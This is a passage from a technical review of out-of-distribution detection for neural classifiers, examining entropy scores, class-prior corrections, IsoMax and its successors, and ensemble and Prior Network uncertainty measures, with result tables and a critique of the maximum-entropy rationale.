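Here $P_{\text{train}}$ and $P_{\text{test}}$ are the densities of training and test images. Where the two are equal, the posterior is the ordinary softmax. If images like the cat photograph are a quarter as common in training as in testing, the logits of 4, 1 and 0 shrink to 1, 0.25 and 0, and the entropy rises to 1.00 nats. Where there are no training images, the posterior is uniform.

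This version comes closest to the idea that the principle calls for uniform predictions on unfamiliar inputs, but it needs an estimate of the test distribution in advance and assumes that test images belong to the trained classes. It can also be too cautious. In a two-class example with only simple features, its predictions on test data had an average entropy of 0.93 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit. With more detailed features, the average entropy fell to 0.73 bits and the average loss fell from 0.74 to 0.53.

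### Uniform predictions and base rates

A simpler argument for a uniform, high-entropy posterior assumes that we know nothing about an unfamiliar input's label or how common the classes are. But if 90% of the training images are cats and 10% are dogs, an image that provides no further information should get the posterior (0.9, 0.1). That posterior has an entropy of only 0.33 nats, compared with 0.50 for a familiar photograph with an 80% chance of being a dog, so an entropy detector would be more likely to flag the familiar photograph.

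If the image belongs to one of the two classes, the base rates are the better prediction. Their expected log loss is 0.33 nats, whereas the log loss of a uniform posterior is always 0.69. An airplane belongs to neither class, so neither prediction can be right. Training a network to give uniform posteriors for outliers therefore makes them easy to detect, but it doesn't make the class probabilities more accurate.

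Kang and colleagues found that the predictions of networks with ordinary training tend towards the base rates as images differ more from the training data. To show how a developer can use this tendency, they trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action instead of class probabilities. The reward was 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten balanced classes, the average reward for naming any given class is −3.5, so a network that predicts these averages will abstain. On CIFAR-10 and three other datasets, these networks abstained more often as images of the trained classes became less like the training data. Ordinary classifiers almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in their training data.

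### Correcting scores for unequal classes

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) attributes two common detector errors to unequal class sizes. Detectors flag familiar images from rare classes as unfamiliar, and they accept unfamiliar images as members of common classes.

In *Detecting Out-of-distribution Data through In-distribution Class Prior*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a correction that compares posteriors with the class shares instead of the uniform distribution. They assume that an unfamiliar image is statistically independent of the trained classes, so by Bayes' rule its class probabilities equal the class shares. This result depends almost entirely on the assumption, which fails for an airplane that happens to have features that distinguish cats from dogs. The assumption also doesn't guarantee that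 a trained network will output these shares.

For the MSP, the correction subtracts each class's share $\pi_k$ from its probability before taking the maximum:

$$\max_k\,\bigl(p_k - \pi_k\bigr)$$

As with the MSP, a lower value means a less familiar image. With 90% cats, the scores are:

| Image | Posterior (cat, dog) | Entropy | Corrected MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.06 | 0.09 |
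| No information | (0.90, 0.10) | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Probably a dog | (0.20, 0.80) | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Cat or dog equally likely | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.69 | 0.40 |

The image with no information now ranks as the least familiar, but the clear cat image comes next, because no cat image can score above 0.10. The correction makes images of rare classes less likely to be flagged as unfamiliar and images of common classes more likely.

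Jiang and colleagues tested several corrected scores on a ResNet-101 trained on a very uneven sample of ImageNet-1K. GradNorm measures how strongly the divergence between the uniform distribution and the posterior depends on the network's weights, and they replaced the uniform distribution with the class shares. They multiplied the energy and ODIN scores by one minus the cosine similarity between the posterior and the class shares. The table gives averages in percent over four sets of unfamiliar images.

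| Score | AUROC, original | AUROC, corrected | FPR@95, original | FPR@95, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 60.0 | 60.7 | 95.4 | 94.5 |
| Energy | 59.9 | 73.0 | 95.3 | 78.8 |
| ODIN | 60.7 | 77.7 | 95.5 | 72.7 |
| GradNorm | 71.3 | 76.1 | 80.5 | 70.1 |

The MSP barely improved, probably because even the largest of 1,000 classes has only a small share to subtract. ODIN's large improvement comes almost entirely from the added cosine factor, which on its own had nearly the same average AUROC, 77.7%. At the temperature of 1,000 used here, the largest probability is close to 0.001 for every image, so ODIN's own score varies little.

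That result depended on which classes were rare. When Jiang and colleagues drew ten other uneven samples at random, the cosine factor averaged 65.5%, below the original GradNorm's 72.4%. The corrected GradNorm still beat the original, averaging 75.1%, but its gain shrank from 4.8 points to 2.7.

The correction also worsened the GradNorm results for common classes. With scene photographs from the SUN collection as unfamiliar data, it raised AUROC from 75.1% to 81.8% for classes with fewer than 20 training images, but lowered it from 73.1% to 68.1% for classes with more than 100.

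### Calibration and the confidence penalty

Overconfidence also matters apart from detection, since people may act on the stated probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it gives its top class a probability of 70%. Calibration concerns averages over a population of inputs, so it requires neither high entropy nor the ability to detect unfamiliar inputs. A two-class classifier that gave "cat" a probability of 0.9 for every photograph would be calibrated on data with 90% cats, but useless as a detector. On inputs from new classes, every answer is wrong, so calibration would require a top probability of zero, but the top probability of a softmax over $K$ classes can't go below $1/K$.

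Other methods add entropy during training to improve accuracy. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, proposed the confidence penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the posterior's entropy from the loss for each training example:

$$-\ln p(y\mid x) - \beta\,H\bigl(p(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)$$

The penalty resembles label smoothing, which moves a little of each label's probability to the other classes. The two differ in the direction of the divergence between the posterior and the uniform distribution. Maximizing entropy and training on uniform targets differ in the same way.

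On handwritten digits, the penalty reduced test error from 1.28% to 1.17%. On CIFAR-10, it reduced error from 7.04% to 6.77%, but it did not help when the researchers also trained on randomly altered copies of the images. They did not test detection of unfamiliar inputs.

The penalty gives up some agreement with the training data in exchange for higher entropy, so it is not an application of the maximum entropy principle with the earlier constraints. The best setting for digits was $\beta = 1$. With ten classes and a label that is certain, this setting minimizes the loss when the correct class gets a probability of 0.48. A network that reached this optimum would be right about 99% of the time but assign its predictions a probability of 48%. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best setting for CIFAR-10, the optimal probability for the correct class is 0.9996, so the penalty mainly stops the weights from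 growing without limit.

### MaxEnt Loss

Neo, Winkler and Chen (2024), in *MaxEnt Loss*, tried to bring constraints back to improve calibration when conditions change. They start from focal loss, a variant of cross-entropy that gives less weight to easy examples, and write it as cross-entropy with an entropy bonus. They then number the classes and add terms that constrain the average class number under the posterior. For ten balanced classes numbered 0 to 9, a global constraint pulls this average towards 4.5, and a local constraint pulls it towards the number of the correct class. Other versions constrain the variance, or both the average and the variance.

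These constraints are hard to interpret when the classes have no natural order. A posterior split evenly between classes 0 and 9 has the same average class number as a uniform one, and renumbering the classes changes which posteriors meet the constraints.

The loss still improved calibration. The table shows the calibration error in percent for the version that constrains the average. This error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

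| Test images | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | MaxEnt Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 14.5 | 9.3 | 8.7 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 10.2 | 8.8 | 6.3 |
| Corrupted Tiny ImageNet | 15.7 | 13.9 | 10.2 |
| Tissue slides | 15.5 | 12.4 | 12.3 |
| Wildlife cameras | 30.6 | 20.8 | 20.0 |
| Satellite images | 39.8 | 33.1 | 5.6 |

On three of the six sets, focal loss alone accounts for nearly all of the improvement over cross-entropy. Accuracy stayed within two points of cross-entropy's, except on Tiny ImageNet, where it fell from 25.2% to 22.0%. With only the global constraints, the networks were underconfident on mildly corrupted images, so more entropy made calibration worse there. Neo and colleagues also expect the method to do poorly if class proportions at test time differ greatly from those in training. All six sets contain trained classes under changed conditions, so the results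 provide little evidence about detecting new classes.

Macêdo and colleagues say they want posteriors with the highest possible entropy, not calibrated probabilities. Without constraints, that would mean a uniform posterior for every input, familiar or not. Flattening all posteriors together doesn't necessarily help detect unfamiliar inputs either. With two classes, dividing every logit by the same temperature above 1 raises the entropy of every prediction that isn't already uniform, but it doesn't change how the inputs rank by entropy, so the AUROC stays the same.

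## A loss function built to produce high-entropy predictions

IsoMax (isotropy maximization loss) is the most direct attempt to detect unfamiliar inputs by making a classifier's predictions flatter. David Macêdo and colleagues at the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil introduced it in August 2019. It differs from ordinary training in two ways. The last layer computes its logits from distances instead of weighted sums, and training multiplies these logits by a constant, the entropic scale, which the classifier drops at test time. Macêdo and colleagues use the maximum entropy principle to justify dropping the scale. The method greatly improves detection in their experiments, but the principle does not explain why.

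### Logits from distances

IsoMax gives each class a prototype, a point in feature space that the network learns along with its other weights. If $h(x)$ is the feature vector of an image and $c_k$ is the prototype of class $k$, the logit is the negative of the distance between them:

$$z_k = -d_k, \qquad d_k = \|h(x) - c_k\|$$

The class with the nearest prototype gets the highest probability. Distance from a prototype grows in every direction, whereas an ordinary logit keeps growing as the feature vector moves further in the direction associated with its class. Macêdo and colleagues call this dependence on direction anisotropy. Because of it, ordinary training can separate the classes without gathering each one into a compact region, and an unfamiliar image may get a high logit even if it lands far from all the training images.

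It matters that the distance is not squared. The negative squared distance is

$$-\|h(x) - c_k\|^2 = -\|h(x)\|^2 + 2\,c_k\cdot h(x) - \|c_k\|^2$$

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. The remaining terms form a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is an ordinary last layer. Macêdo and colleagues also found that networks with squared distances were harder to train and worse at detection.

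Plain distances limit how confident the classifier can be. By the triangle inequality, the distances from an image to two prototypes can't differ by more than the distance between the prototypes themselves:

$$|d_j - d_k| \le \|c_j - c_k\|$$

The gap between two logits therefore has a ceiling, however far away the image lies. Ordinary logits have no such ceiling.

However, a ceiling does not make distant predictions uniform. Suppose there are two classes, with prototypes at 0 and 2 on a line. An image at 2 has distances of 2 and 0, which gives the second class a probability of 0.88 if no scale is applied. An image at 1,000 has distances of 1,000 and 998, and the second class again gets 0.88. The two predictions have the same entropy, even though the first image is on a prototype, because entropy depends only on the differences between distances. As an image moves away in the direction of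 a unit vector $u$, its posterior approaches a softmax with logits $u\cdot c_k$, which is uniform only if $u\cdot c_k$ is the same for every class.

### Training with a scale and testing without it

The entropic scale is 10 for every network and data set. The probability of class $k$ is

$$\text{in training: } \frac{e^{-10\,d_k}}{\sum_j e^{-10\,d_j}} \qquad\qquad \text{at test time: } \frac{e^{-d_k}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j}}$$

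Take ten classes and an image at a distance of 1 from the correct prototype and 2 from the other nine. The correct class gets

$$\frac{e^{-10}}{e^{-10}+9e^{-20}} = 0.9996 \text{ in training,} \qquad \frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1}+9e^{-2}} = 0.23 \text{ at test time}$$

The training loss for this image is 0.0004, so further training on it can barely reduce the loss. At test time the posterior has an entropy of 2.23 nats, close to the maximum of 2.30, and the predicted class is the same. Without the scale during training, the network would need a gap of 10 between the distances, instead of 1, to reach the same loss.

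Dropping the scale is the same as applying a temperature of 10 to the probabilities used in training. ODIN and similar methods also change the temperature, but they do so on a network already trained in the ordinary way. The entropic scale is present throughout training, so it affects the weights of every layer.

The method needs no outliers and adds almost no computation. On an ordinary processor, a DenseNet trained with the usual loss took about 18 milliseconds to classify an image and compute its MSP. A DenseNet trained with IsoMax took about 19 milliseconds to classify an image and compute the entropy of its prediction. Preparing the altered input image that ODIN requires took over 240 milliseconds.

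Macêdo and colleagues describe their "entropic score" as the negative entropy, which would be higher for familiar images, but the formula they print, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, is the entropy itself. Someone who implements the printed formula and treats a high value as a sign of familiarity would turn an AUROC of 97% into 3%.

### Results on small images

Macêdo and colleagues trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house-number images. They used a 34-layer ResNet and a 100-layer DenseNet, in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers. The unfamiliar images came from resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and the LSUN scenes, and from either CIFAR-10 or SVHN, depending on the training set.

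The method first appeared in *Isotropic Maximization Loss and Entropic Score* (2019). The final version of that paper, from 2021, separates the effect of the loss from the effect of the score. The table gives TNR@TPR95, the share of unfamiliar images detected, for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 with house numbers as the unfamiliar data:

| Training loss | MSP | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.2% | 33.2% |
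| IsoMax | 64.5% | 77.0% |

Training with IsoMax instead of the ordinary loss doubles the share of house numbers that the MSP detects. Replacing the MSP with entropy as the score adds 12.5 points with IsoMax, but only 1 point with the ordinary loss.

However, entropy did worse than the MSP on IsoMax networks trained on CIFAR-100 when the unfamiliar data were house numbers. Entropy scored 23.4% against the MSP's 27.5% for DenseNet, and 20.2% against 22.5% for ResNet.

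The extended paper gives averages over five training runs. These are the DenseNet results, in percent, with entropy as the score for both losses:

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | TNR@TPR95, ordinary | TNR@TPR95, IsoMax | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, IsoMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 33.1 | 77.1 | 86.8 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 59.7 | 88.1 | 94.1 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 69.6 | 94.6 | 95.8 | 98.9 |
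| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 24.8 | 23.6 | 81.8 | 88.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 23.8 | 49.0 | 78.7 | 92.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 24.3 | 63.1 | 77.8 | 94.8 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 83.7 | 94.1 | 96.9 | 98.5 |

With CIFAR-100 as the familiar images and house numbers as the unfamiliar ones, IsoMax raised AUROC by 7 points but detected no more house numbers at the fixed threshold. The familiar images with the highest entropy determine that threshold, so their entropy probably still overlapped with that of many house numbers.

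The extended paper reports surprisingly small standard deviations, below 1 point for nearly all of these results. *Enhanced Isotropy Maximization Loss* (Macêdo and Ludermir, 2021) reports much more variation across five training runs of the same type of DenseNet on CIFAR-10. IsoMax's TNR@TPR95 on house numbers was 78.6%, with a standard deviation of 9.0 points, while the ordinary loss scored 40.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.3. IsoMax's lead is much larger than this variation, but a difference of a few points between two versions of the method may be due to chance.

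Macêdo and colleagues also tested IsoMax on text. They trained a small recurrent network to sort newsgroup posts by topic and tested it on film reviews, image captions and restaurant reviews. Switching from ordinary training with the MSP to IsoMax with entropy raised AUROC from 85.4% to 90.0% for film reviews, from 80.9% to 82.7% for captions and from 82.5% to 88.2% for restaurant reviews. Because the loss and the score changed together, we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

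### Changing the scale

Macêdo and colleagues trained DenseNets on house numbers with scales of 1, 3 and 10. Each increase in scale raised the average entropy at test time and improved detection on all the unfamiliar sets. IsoMax did better than the ordinary loss even with a scale of 1, so using distances helps even without any flattening. Across the other data sets and networks, detection stopped improving at a scale of about 10. Letting the network learn the scale made little difference.

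Average entropy and detection rise together in these results, but each scale also produces a different network. Macêdo and colleagues therefore also took the network trained with a scale of 1 and changed only the temperature at test time, to 0.1 or 10. Both settings gave worse detection than training with a scale of 10 and then removing it. A temperature of 10 flattens every non-uniform posterior, so flatter posteriors alone can't explain the better detection. The features that the network learns under the scale must also matter.

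Label smoothing is another test, because it also discourages confident predictions. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the training target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each other class. An IsoMax network that met this target exactly would have a gap of 0.45 between the distances. Once the scale was removed, its posteriors for familiar images would have an entropy of 2.29 nats, compared with 2.23 in the earlier example.

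When Macêdo and colleagues added smoothing to IsoMax, AUROC fell in all six combinations of network and training data. If higher entropy were what improves detection, smoothing should have helped or at least done no harm. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, AUROC fell from 97.3% to 80.8%, even though they had used unfamiliar images to choose the amount of smoothing. With the ordinary loss, smoothing raised the same DenseNet's AUROC from 91.9% to 94.9%.

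### The argument from the maximum entropy principle

The maximum entropy principle first appeared in the method's abstract in August 2020, when the method was a year old. The June 2020 abstract attributed poor detection "mainly" to the anisotropy of the ordinary loss. The August version added that ordinary networks produce low-entropy posteriors, contrary to the principle. The authors may have had the idea earlier, since an abstract leaves out much of a paper.

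In the extended paper, Macêdo and colleagues take Jaynes's rule to mean that a classifier's posteriors should be as underconfident as possible "as long as they match the correct predictions". Removing the entropic scale flattens the posterior without changing any prediction, so they argue that the flatter posterior represents the available knowledge just as well. They prefer it because it has higher entropy.

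As the paper argues, removing the scale preserves the predicted class, because dividing all logits by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. It also raises entropy, except when all the distances are already equal. The argument is weak in assuming that the posterior has to match only the predicted class.

If that were the only constraint, the principle would require far more than removing a scale of 10. A ten-class classifier could give 0.1009 to the predicted class and 0.0999 to each of the others for every image, familiar or not, without changing any predicted class or losing accuracy. Its entropy would be almost exactly 2.30 nats everywhere. Dividing an ordinary classifier's logits by a million would have the same effect on its entropy. The argument therefore gives no reason to choose a factor of 10, or to use distances rather than weighted sums.

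The training data also contain more information than the predicted class. One example is the average distance between an image and its correct prototype, which is a known average of the kind that Jaynes's rule uses. Suppose every training image is like the one in the example, so that this average is 1. A posterior also implies an expected distance, which is the distance to each prototype weighted by the probability of its class:

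$$\text{with the scale: } 0.9996\times 1 + 0.0004\times 2 = 1.0004 \qquad \text{without it: } 0.23\times 1 + 0.77\times 2 = 1.77$$

Only the posterior with the scale agrees almost exactly with the known average. The flatter posterior has more entropy because it doesn't use that average, just as a uniform forecast for Jaynes's die leaves out the reported average of 4.5.

With fixed features and an ordinary last layer, minimizing cross-entropy is a way of maximizing entropy under constraints, even when the resulting posteriors are confident. Macêdo and colleagues instead see a conflict between cross-entropy and the maximum entropy principle. They use cross-entropy anyway because they think maximizing entropy directly would take too much computation.

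They answer some of these objections in the same paper. They describe the principle as "a theoretical motivation", point out that training never calculates the entropy, and say they cannot state that IsoMax produces the maximum entropy posterior. They claim only that its entropies are high enough to improve detection significantly. That claim is about experimental results, so the objections to the derivation don't affect it.

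The wording is stronger in Macêdo's doctoral thesis on the method and its successors, *Towards Robust Deep Learning using Entropic Losses* (2022), where Macêdo writes that the arguments from the principle "establish the theoretical foundation" of the losses. Macêdo recalls in the acknowledgements that "Why does it work?" was the first question the deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio asked when they discussed out-of-distribution detection.

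### How removing the scale can help

Removing the scale can improve detection only if it changes how images rank by entropy. With two classes, removing the scale never changes that ranking, and neither does any change of temperature.

With more classes, the ranking can change. The next table gives the entropy in nats of three invented images in a ten-class problem:

| Image | Distances to the ten prototypes | Variance of the distances | Entropy with the scale | Entropy without it |
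|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, clear | one at 1, nine at 2 | 0.09 | 0.004 | 2.23 |
| Familiar, torn between two classes | two at 1, eight at 2 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 2.19 |
| Unfamiliar | one at 1, nine at 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 2.29 |

With the scale, the image that is ambiguous between two classes has the highest entropy, so a detector would flag it before the unfamiliar one. Without the scale, the unfamiliar image has the highest entropy. Removing the scale acts like a high temperature, at which entropy falls as the logits vary more across all the classes. The ambiguous image's distances vary the most because it is equally close to two prototypes but clearly further from the other eight.

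The distances that Macêdo and colleagues measured fit this explanation. In their IsoMax networks, an unfamiliar image tended to be about equally far from every prototype, while a familiar image was clearly nearer to its own prototype than to the rest. Entropy reflects this difference because it depends on all the distances. Scoring images by the variance of their distances would test the explanation directly. If variance worked as well as entropy, the high entropy of the posteriors would be a by-product of a useful ranking rather than its cause.

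The explanation covers only what happens at test time, not why networks trained with a scale of 10 arrange familiar and unfamiliar images in this way.

### IsoMax+ replaces entropy with distance

Macêdo and Ludermir revised the loss in 2021 and called the new version IsoMax+. They argued that short feature vectors tend to produce high entropy in the original, so a familiar image with a short vector may look unfamiliar. This sensitivity to length can also be useful, because a short vector is often a real sign that an image lacks what the network learned to look for, as the digit experiments of Dhamija and colleagues showed. IsoMax+ removes the sensitivity by rescaling every feature vector and prototype to length 1. The distance between two such vectors is never more than 2, so the loss also multiplies all the distances by a single learned number.

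Macêdo and Ludermir then stopped using entropy as the score. Their minimum distance score is simply the distance to the nearest prototype, and a larger distance means a less familiar image. The table compares both scores on both losses by AUROC in percent, averaged over house numbers, Tiny ImageNet and LSUN:

| Network | Training data | IsoMax, entropy | IsoMax, distance | IsoMax+, entropy | IsoMax+, distance |
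|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-100 | CIFAR-10 | 97.1 | 65.5 | 97.9 | 99.0 |
| DenseNet-100 | CIFAR-100 | 90.8 | 50.1 | 94.0 | 97.0 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 83.7 | 95.2 | 97.3 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100 | 83.3 | 61.9 | 84.4 | 88.6 |

In the original IsoMax, the nearest distance detects unfamiliar images poorly, and for the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 it is no better than guessing. This agrees with the measured distances, which showed that an unfamiliar image could be as close to all the prototypes as a familiar image is to its own class's prototype. With IsoMax+, unfamiliar images lie further from the prototypes, and the nearest distance detects them better than entropy does in all four cases.

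Multiplying or dividing all the distances by 10 does not change which images are furthest from their nearest prototype, so the minimum distance score ranks images the same way whether or not the classifier drops the entropic scale at test time. IsoMax+ gets its best results with this score, which does not use the entropy of the posterior.

The scale can still influence training, but less directly than before. The loss depends only on the product of the scale and the learned multiplier, so a network could in principle compensate for a different scale by learning a different multiplier.

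### DisMax brings entropy back as one term

A third version came from Macêdo, Zanchettin and Ludermir (2022), in *Distinction Maximization Loss*. DisMax adds the average distance to all the prototypes to each class's own distance. The addition is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax and leaves the probabilities unchanged. It does affect the new score, which combines the largest logit, the average logit and the entropy. If $d_{\min}$ is the distance to the nearest prototype and $\bar d$ is the average distance, the score works out, with its sign reversed so that a higher value means less familiar, as

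$$d_{\min} + 3\,\bar d + H(p)$$

The average distance helps because, in DisMax networks, familiar images are usually closer to the class prototypes than unfamiliar images are, even when the prototypes belong to the wrong classes. The combined score generally did better than the minimum distance alone, but that comparison doesn't isolate the entropy term's contribution. On CIFAR, the three researchers found that the MSP worked better for unfamiliar images close to the training data, so they used it instead in that case.

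DisMax has an optional step that raises entropy during training. It cuts four training images into patches, joins the patches into one image, and sets a target probability of one quarter for each of the four classes. The paper presents this step as another application of the maximum entropy principle. Its effect on detection was mixed. In a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, it raised the share of Tiny ImageNet images detected from 86.6% to 99.0%, but lowered the share of house-number images detected from 92.9% to 66.6%. In a ResNet-34 trained on Tiny ImageNet, it lowered AUROC on all four unfamiliar sets, in one case from 99.7% to 92.9%.

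In the DisMax paper, Macêdo and colleagues write that IsoMax-type losses produce underestimated probabilities in order to obey the maximum entropy principle, and that developers should therefore calibrate them by fitting a temperature after training. If flatter posteriors represented the available knowledge better, there would be no reason to correct them.

### Images close to the training data

The large gains in the first two papers all occur when the unfamiliar images are house numbers, scenes, resized Tiny ImageNet images or, for classifiers of house numbers, photographs of objects. The DisMax paper adds a harder test, with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data for classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. The table gives TNR@TPR95 in percent, using the MSP for ordinary training and the minimum distance for IsoMax+. The DisMax column shows the version with joined images, scored by the MSP for CIFAR-10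 and by the combined score for Tiny ImageNet.

| Network | Unfamiliar data | Ordinary | IsoMax+ | DisMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-100 | CIFAR-10 | 17.6 | 17.2 | 22.1 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 19.4 | 18.0 | 22.0 |
| WideResNet-28 | CIFAR-10 | 21.8 | 19.0 | 24.6 |
| DenseNet-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 18.1 | 71.6 | 99.0 |
| ResNet-34 | Tiny ImageNet | 20.6 | 43.3 | 85.4 |
| WideResNet-28 | Tiny ImageNet | 26.7 | 66.9 | 96.3 |

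On CIFAR-10 images, IsoMax+ was slightly worse than ordinary training with all three networks, and DisMax was only 3 to 5 points better. On Tiny ImageNet, both improved greatly on ordinary training. Both image sets consist of small pictures of everyday objects, and the OpenOOD benchmark counts both as near OOD for CIFAR-100, so part of the gain on Tiny ImageNet may come from how its images were resized, which leaves visual traces unrelated to the objects in them.

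Results were better for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data. In this setup, IsoMax+ raised the area under the precision–recall curve, for which higher is also better, by about 4 to 5 points on each of the three networks.

DisMax also improved detection on larger images. For a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, AUROC on a difficult set called ImageNet-O rose from 52.4% to 75.8%, and accuracy stayed nearly the same, at 69.6% compared with 69.9%. But ImageNet-O consists of photographs chosen because an ordinary classifier had labelled them with high confidence, so the test puts ordinary training at a disadvantage.

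The later results also qualify the claim that these losses do not reduce accuracy. Macêdo and Ludermir count a method as meeting this claim if its accuracy is never more than one percent below that of ordinary training. IsoMax+ met this standard in their own paper but not in the DisMax paper, where a ResNet-34 trained with IsoMax+ reached 63.7% accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 65.6% for ordinary training, and 76.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 77.7%.

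### Evidence from other groups

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the researchers who designed the losses. The closest outside comparison is by Genç and colleagues, who tested four training losses on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 under the OpenOOD rules. One was a prototype loss, which, like IsoMax, compares features with a learned point for each class. It matched ordinary cross-entropy in accuracy on familiar images, but cross-entropy gave the most consistent detection across near and far OOD data. They did not test IsoMax itself, so the result applies to prototype losses in general and does not show whether the entropic scale would have changed the outcome.

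Another group applied IsoMax+ to sales records. *Enhancing Out of Distribution Detection for Retail Time Series Data* describes a system that turns the records into spectrograms, images of how the frequencies in a signal change over time, and classifies those. It reached an AUROC of 91%. This result shows that the loss can work outside photographs and text, but not how much of the performance came from the loss rather than the network and the data. A fairer test of the entropic scale would train the same networks with and without it, score them with entropy, the MSP and the nearest distance, and include unfamiliar images that differ from the training data only in their classes.

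## Uncertainty about the label and unfamiliarity of the input

IsoMax and its successors change how widely a classifier spreads its probability, but entropy still measures only how undecided the classifier is among its trained classes, not whether the input comes from the same source as the training data. Suppose a sloppy handwritten digit from the training source could equally well be a 4 or a 9. The best posterior gives each class a probability of one half, which has an entropy of 0.69 nats, so a detector with a threshold below that flags the digit as unfamiliar. Better training cannot remove this false alarm, because a better classifier comes even closer to one half for each.

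Researchers describe this difference as one between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real ambiguity or noise in the input, and more training data does not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little training data. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) describe it as high for an unseen input and lower once that input joins the training set. They add that aleatoric uncertainty is meaningful only for familiar inputs, because it is the spread of labels one might observe for an input. There is therefore no correct aleatoric uncertainty for an airplane shown to an animal classifier.

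### Splitting the entropy of an ensemble

A single posterior cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty, but several posteriors for the same input might. A deep ensemble is a group of networks, often five, that learn from the same data but start from different random weights. Its prediction is the average of their posteriors, and the entropy of that average is the predictive entropy. For $M$ members with posteriors $p^{(1)},\dots,p^{(M)}$ and average $\bar p$, it splits into two parts:

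$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\bigl(p^{(m)}\bigr) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{k} p^{(m)}_k \ln\frac{p^{(m)}_k}{\bar p_k}$$

The first part is the expected entropy, the average of the members' entropies. The second is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the members to their mean. It equals the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, and it is zero only if all members give the same posterior. Researchers usually interpret expected entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information as epistemic uncertainty.

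Two ensembles with two members each can have the same average posterior for opposite reasons:

| Ensemble | First member | Second member | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members agree | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Members are certain of opposite labels | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The first ensemble matches the case of the digit that could be a 4 or a 9. In the second, two networks trained on the same data extrapolate in opposite directions, which suggests that the data did not determine the answer. Predictive entropy is 0.69 nats for both ensembles, so it cannot distinguish between them.

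The same split applies to a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. Its predictions average over many networks drawn from that distribution.

Mutual information can't be measured with a single network. Either member of the second ensemble, used alone, would have an entropy of zero for this input. Mukhoti and colleagues prove more generally that if two inputs have the same predictive entropy but one has more mutual information, at least one member gives that input lower entropy than the other. An operator who trains only one network can't know in advance whether it is such a member.

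### Prior Networks

In *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) tried to use one network to separate ambiguity from unfamiliarity. They call aleatoric uncertainty "data uncertainty" and epistemic uncertainty "model uncertainty", and add distributional uncertainty, which arises when test inputs come from a different distribution than the training data.

A Prior Network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over posteriors. It has one positive parameter per class, the concentration $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$. Dividing each concentration by the sum of all of them gives the average posterior, which is the softmax of the $z_k$. For a given average, larger concentrations gather the distribution more closely around it.

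With three classes, logits of 4.6 each give concentrations of about 100, and logits of 0 give concentrations of 1. The softmax gives each class a probability of one third in both cases. But concentrations of 100 put nearly all the probability on posteriors close to one third for each class, which suits a familiar but ambiguous image. Concentrations of 1 make every possible posterior equally likely, which suits an unfamiliar image.

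Malinin and Gales recommend differential entropy as the score, which replaces the sum in Shannon's formula with an integral over all posteriors. It is about −0.7 for the flat distribution and −4.5 for the concentrated one, and a higher value means a less familiar input. Ordinary cross-entropy training doesn't determine the overall level of the logits, so Malinin and Gales also train on outliers, with the flat distribution as the target. They justify that target by applying the principle of indifference to posteriors rather than classes.

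In one experiment, researchers added strong random noise to handwritten digits in both training and testing, so that many familiar digits became hard to read. The unfamiliar data were characters from other alphabets. The table gives AUROC in percent. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble by repeating the prediction with different random parts of one network switched off.

| Score | Clean images | Noisy images |
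|---|---|---|
| Entropy, ordinary network | 98.8 | 58.4 |
| Mutual information, Monte Carlo dropout | 99.3 | 79.1 |
| Differential entropy, Prior Network | 100.0 | 99.8 |

Entropy's detection score fell almost to the level of guessing, while differential entropy's barely changed. The comparison favours the Prior Network, since it was the only model trained on outliers. But training on outliers was not enough by itself, because mutual information computed from the same network's Dirichlet distribution fell to 22.3% on the noisy images, far worse than guessing.

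### Dirty-MNIST

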